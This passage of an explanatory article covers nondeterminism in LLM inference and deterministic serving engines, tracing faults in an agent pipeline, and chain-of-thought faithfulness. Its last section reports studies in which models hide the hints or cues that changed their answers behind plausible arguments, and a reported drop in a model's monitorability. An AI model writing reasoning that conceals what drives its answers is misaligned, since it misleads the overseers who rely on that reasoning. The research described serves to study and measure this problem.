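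Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that identical requests can produce different outputs mainly because the batch changes, meaning the group of requests that a server processes together. A common explanation is that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, but a model normally generates text without any operation whose result depends on that order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same numbers.

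*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how other people's requests can change the order of additions. Suppose a GPU with two processors must add four numbers for each request. With one request, it gives each processor two of the numbers and then combines the results. With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to add all four numbers of a request from left to right. With the numbers above, the first method returns 1010 and the second returns 1000. The result therefore depends on the server's load, which a user can neither see nor control.

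Real rounding errors are much smaller, but they can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

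Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but in an agent, a similar difference in output can lead to a different action. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 queries from a benchmark for tool requests and found that changing the batch shape changed the generated request in two of them. That is about 1%, but a long run contains many requests, so there are more chances for one to change.

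They also found variation when a request ran alone. On an H100 GPU, a default component for computing attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) produced different texts in repeated runs of the same prompt. In one case, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens. The variation stopped when the team disabled that component. Thinking Machines Lab identifies batching as the main cause of variation, but removing its effect does not always make the output repeatable.

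### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. For attention, it split the lists into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. A list of 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even if four pieces of 250 would divide the work evenly among the processors. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

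The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first deterministic version. An improvement to attention reduced this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard software took.

Developers soon added the method to SGLang. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer than normal mode on average with the two faster attention components. In one 50-trial test, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for prompts with the same prefix length, compared with one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. SGLang uses a user-supplied seed to generate a random adjustment to each token's score, then picks the token with the highest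 total, so the same seed gives the same sample. LMSYS recommended the mode primarily for debugging and reproducibility.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

By 2026, both vLLM and SGLang had modes meant to make results repeatable, but these did not work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the complete list of token scores stayed identical to the last bit when they put a prompt in different batches, split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes, or reused stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. They also tested whether the scores from generating a text one token at a time exactly matched those from feeding in the finished text.

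The table shows how many comparisons matched. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the software that computes attention:

| Model and engine | Batches | Chunks | Generated or fed in | Reused beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM default | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 or Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
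| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Either model, Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

A mismatch can be as small as one bit and need not change the chosen token, but it means these modes do not guarantee the same output for every model. The third comparison also matters for auditors, who might feed the recorded text back into the model to find out how probable each token was. With most of the deterministic settings tested on Gemma, the recomputed scores would usually differ slightly from those originally used to choose the tokens.

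Vosti, the engine built by Qin and colleagues, fixes the order of the arithmetic in advance and reuses stored results only when the tokens that produced them match exactly. The team used automated proof tools to verify that scheduling and storage cannot change a request's scores, and that the arithmetic for a request is the same in every batch. The proof assumes that some parts are correct, including the compiler that produces the GPU code. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either engine's normal mode. Determinism in this sense does not imply correctness, since an engine that made the same arithmetic mistake every time would also be deterministic.

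Other systems try to reduce the cost, which Zhao and colleagues put at up to 74% of a server's throughput for batch-invariant operations:

- CoRun processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in a batch of fixed size, with dummy requests in the empty places. The standard operations then see the same shape every time. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant operations and 32.6 with CoRun.
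- BlockLock lets requests share the processing of prompts but fixes the dimensions of the batch and the position of a protected request within it. The faster of its two versions added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary PyTorch batching, and was more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.
- LLM-42 generates text quickly by the ordinary method, checks it and goes back if it differs from the reproducible result. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need determinism.

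CoRun's guarantee holds only if the model weights, settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. BlockLock's holds only for one fixed deployment. A company that runs its own model could keep all of this unchanged for a while. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot, and can no longer regenerate a run once the provider retires the model. Storing the model's replies costs less than preserving the deployment and still allows an exact replay.

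### Finding the faulty step

Suppose a shop uses a three-step pipeline to decide whether a customer can return a kettle. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. On 5 June, the pipeline refuses a return, and the customer complains. The trace contains these steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model finds the delivery date | "Ordered 3 May. Delivered 12 May." | 3 May |
| 2. Code counts the days to 5 June | 3 May | 33 |
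| 3. Model applies the rule and replies | 33 days, limit 30 | "Sorry, the return period has ended." |

The final reply is wrong because the first step returned the wrong date, although its input contained the right one. The second step counted correctly, and the third applied the rule correctly to the number it received. If the email had not contained the delivery date, the table would have shown a problem with the source of the data instead.

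A programmer can test this diagnosis by replacing the first output with "12 May" and continuing the run. The code now returns 24 days. The interpreter must call the model again for the third step, because the recorded reply was to a prompt about 33 days. If the model now approves the return, correcting the first step was enough to correct the result. If it still refuses, the third step also has a fault, which the first mistake had hidden.

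Since the model samples its replies, one new reply is weak evidence, so the programmer should run the third step several times with each number of days. Finding out why the first step failed also takes repeated runs. If the prompt asked only for "the date", for example, the programmer could change this to "the delivery date" and compare how often each version returns 12 May. A single trace shows which prompt to test, but not how often that prompt fails.

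### Evidence from people and tools

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, developed this way of working before agents became common. It studied how to divide difficult reasoning into small tasks that people could check separately. It also built the Interactive Composition Explorer, a tool that displays the calls in a language model program as a tree, with the inputs and outputs of each call.

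In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought used such traces to improve programs that answer questions about scientific papers. They compared the program's answers with reference answers, searched the trace for the step that failed, and then rewrote that step or divided it further. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% with a less divided program to 65%. On questions about language processing papers, it rose from 38% to 69%. The comparison does not separate the benefit of inspecting traces from the benefit of dividing the task.

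Automatic diagnosis has proved harder. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify both from the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for naming the step was right in 14.2%.

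These logs were much longer than the kettle example, and an early mistake may do no harm until many steps later. The models also dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, the study shows that a mistake can be hard to find even in a complete log. A pipeline with typed steps and recorded dependencies narrows the search, because a tool can skip every step that did not contribute to the wrong value.

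### What stated reasoning leaves out

A trace contains the text the model wrote, but not the computation that produced it. In the compiler run, for instance, the trace shows that GPT-3.5 called its answer complete before it picked `submit`, but not how much the remark influenced the choice.

An interpreter can test for such an influence by replacing the remark with "Yes, two problems remain", keeping everything else the same and scoring `edit` and `submit` again. If `edit` now wins, the remark influences the choice. If the scores barely move, something else in the document determined it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., Anthropic, 2023) used similar tests, cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the final answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, so on some the model evidently relied little on what it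 had written.

Reasoning is called faithful if it matches what drives the answer. Even text that influences the answer can be unfaithful, because it may omit what led the model to write it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was A. The models often moved towards the answer the cue favoured and gave plausible arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the cue.

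Models trained to reason at length can also omit from their reasoning something that influenced their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The other traces gave an argument for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it.

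Hints are a demanding test because a model can use one without writing anything down. By contrast, a model may be unable to complete a long calculation without using intermediate results from its own text. Stated reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative on tasks that the model could not do without it.

These studies used older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and other outputs. Users can inspect less than OpenAI can because Astra's full reasoning is hidden from them.

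The text passed between calls is firmer evidence than the reasoning within them. In STA's example, the `edit` prompt receives only the question and the latest answer, so the thoughts that the model wrote in `initial` can affect `edit` only through that answer, whether or not they were faithful. The third step of the kettle pipeline could not have used the delivery date, because its input contained only a number of days and a limit. If one long call had done all three steps, the trace would contain the same email and the same refusal, but the only record of what happened in between would be the model's own account.
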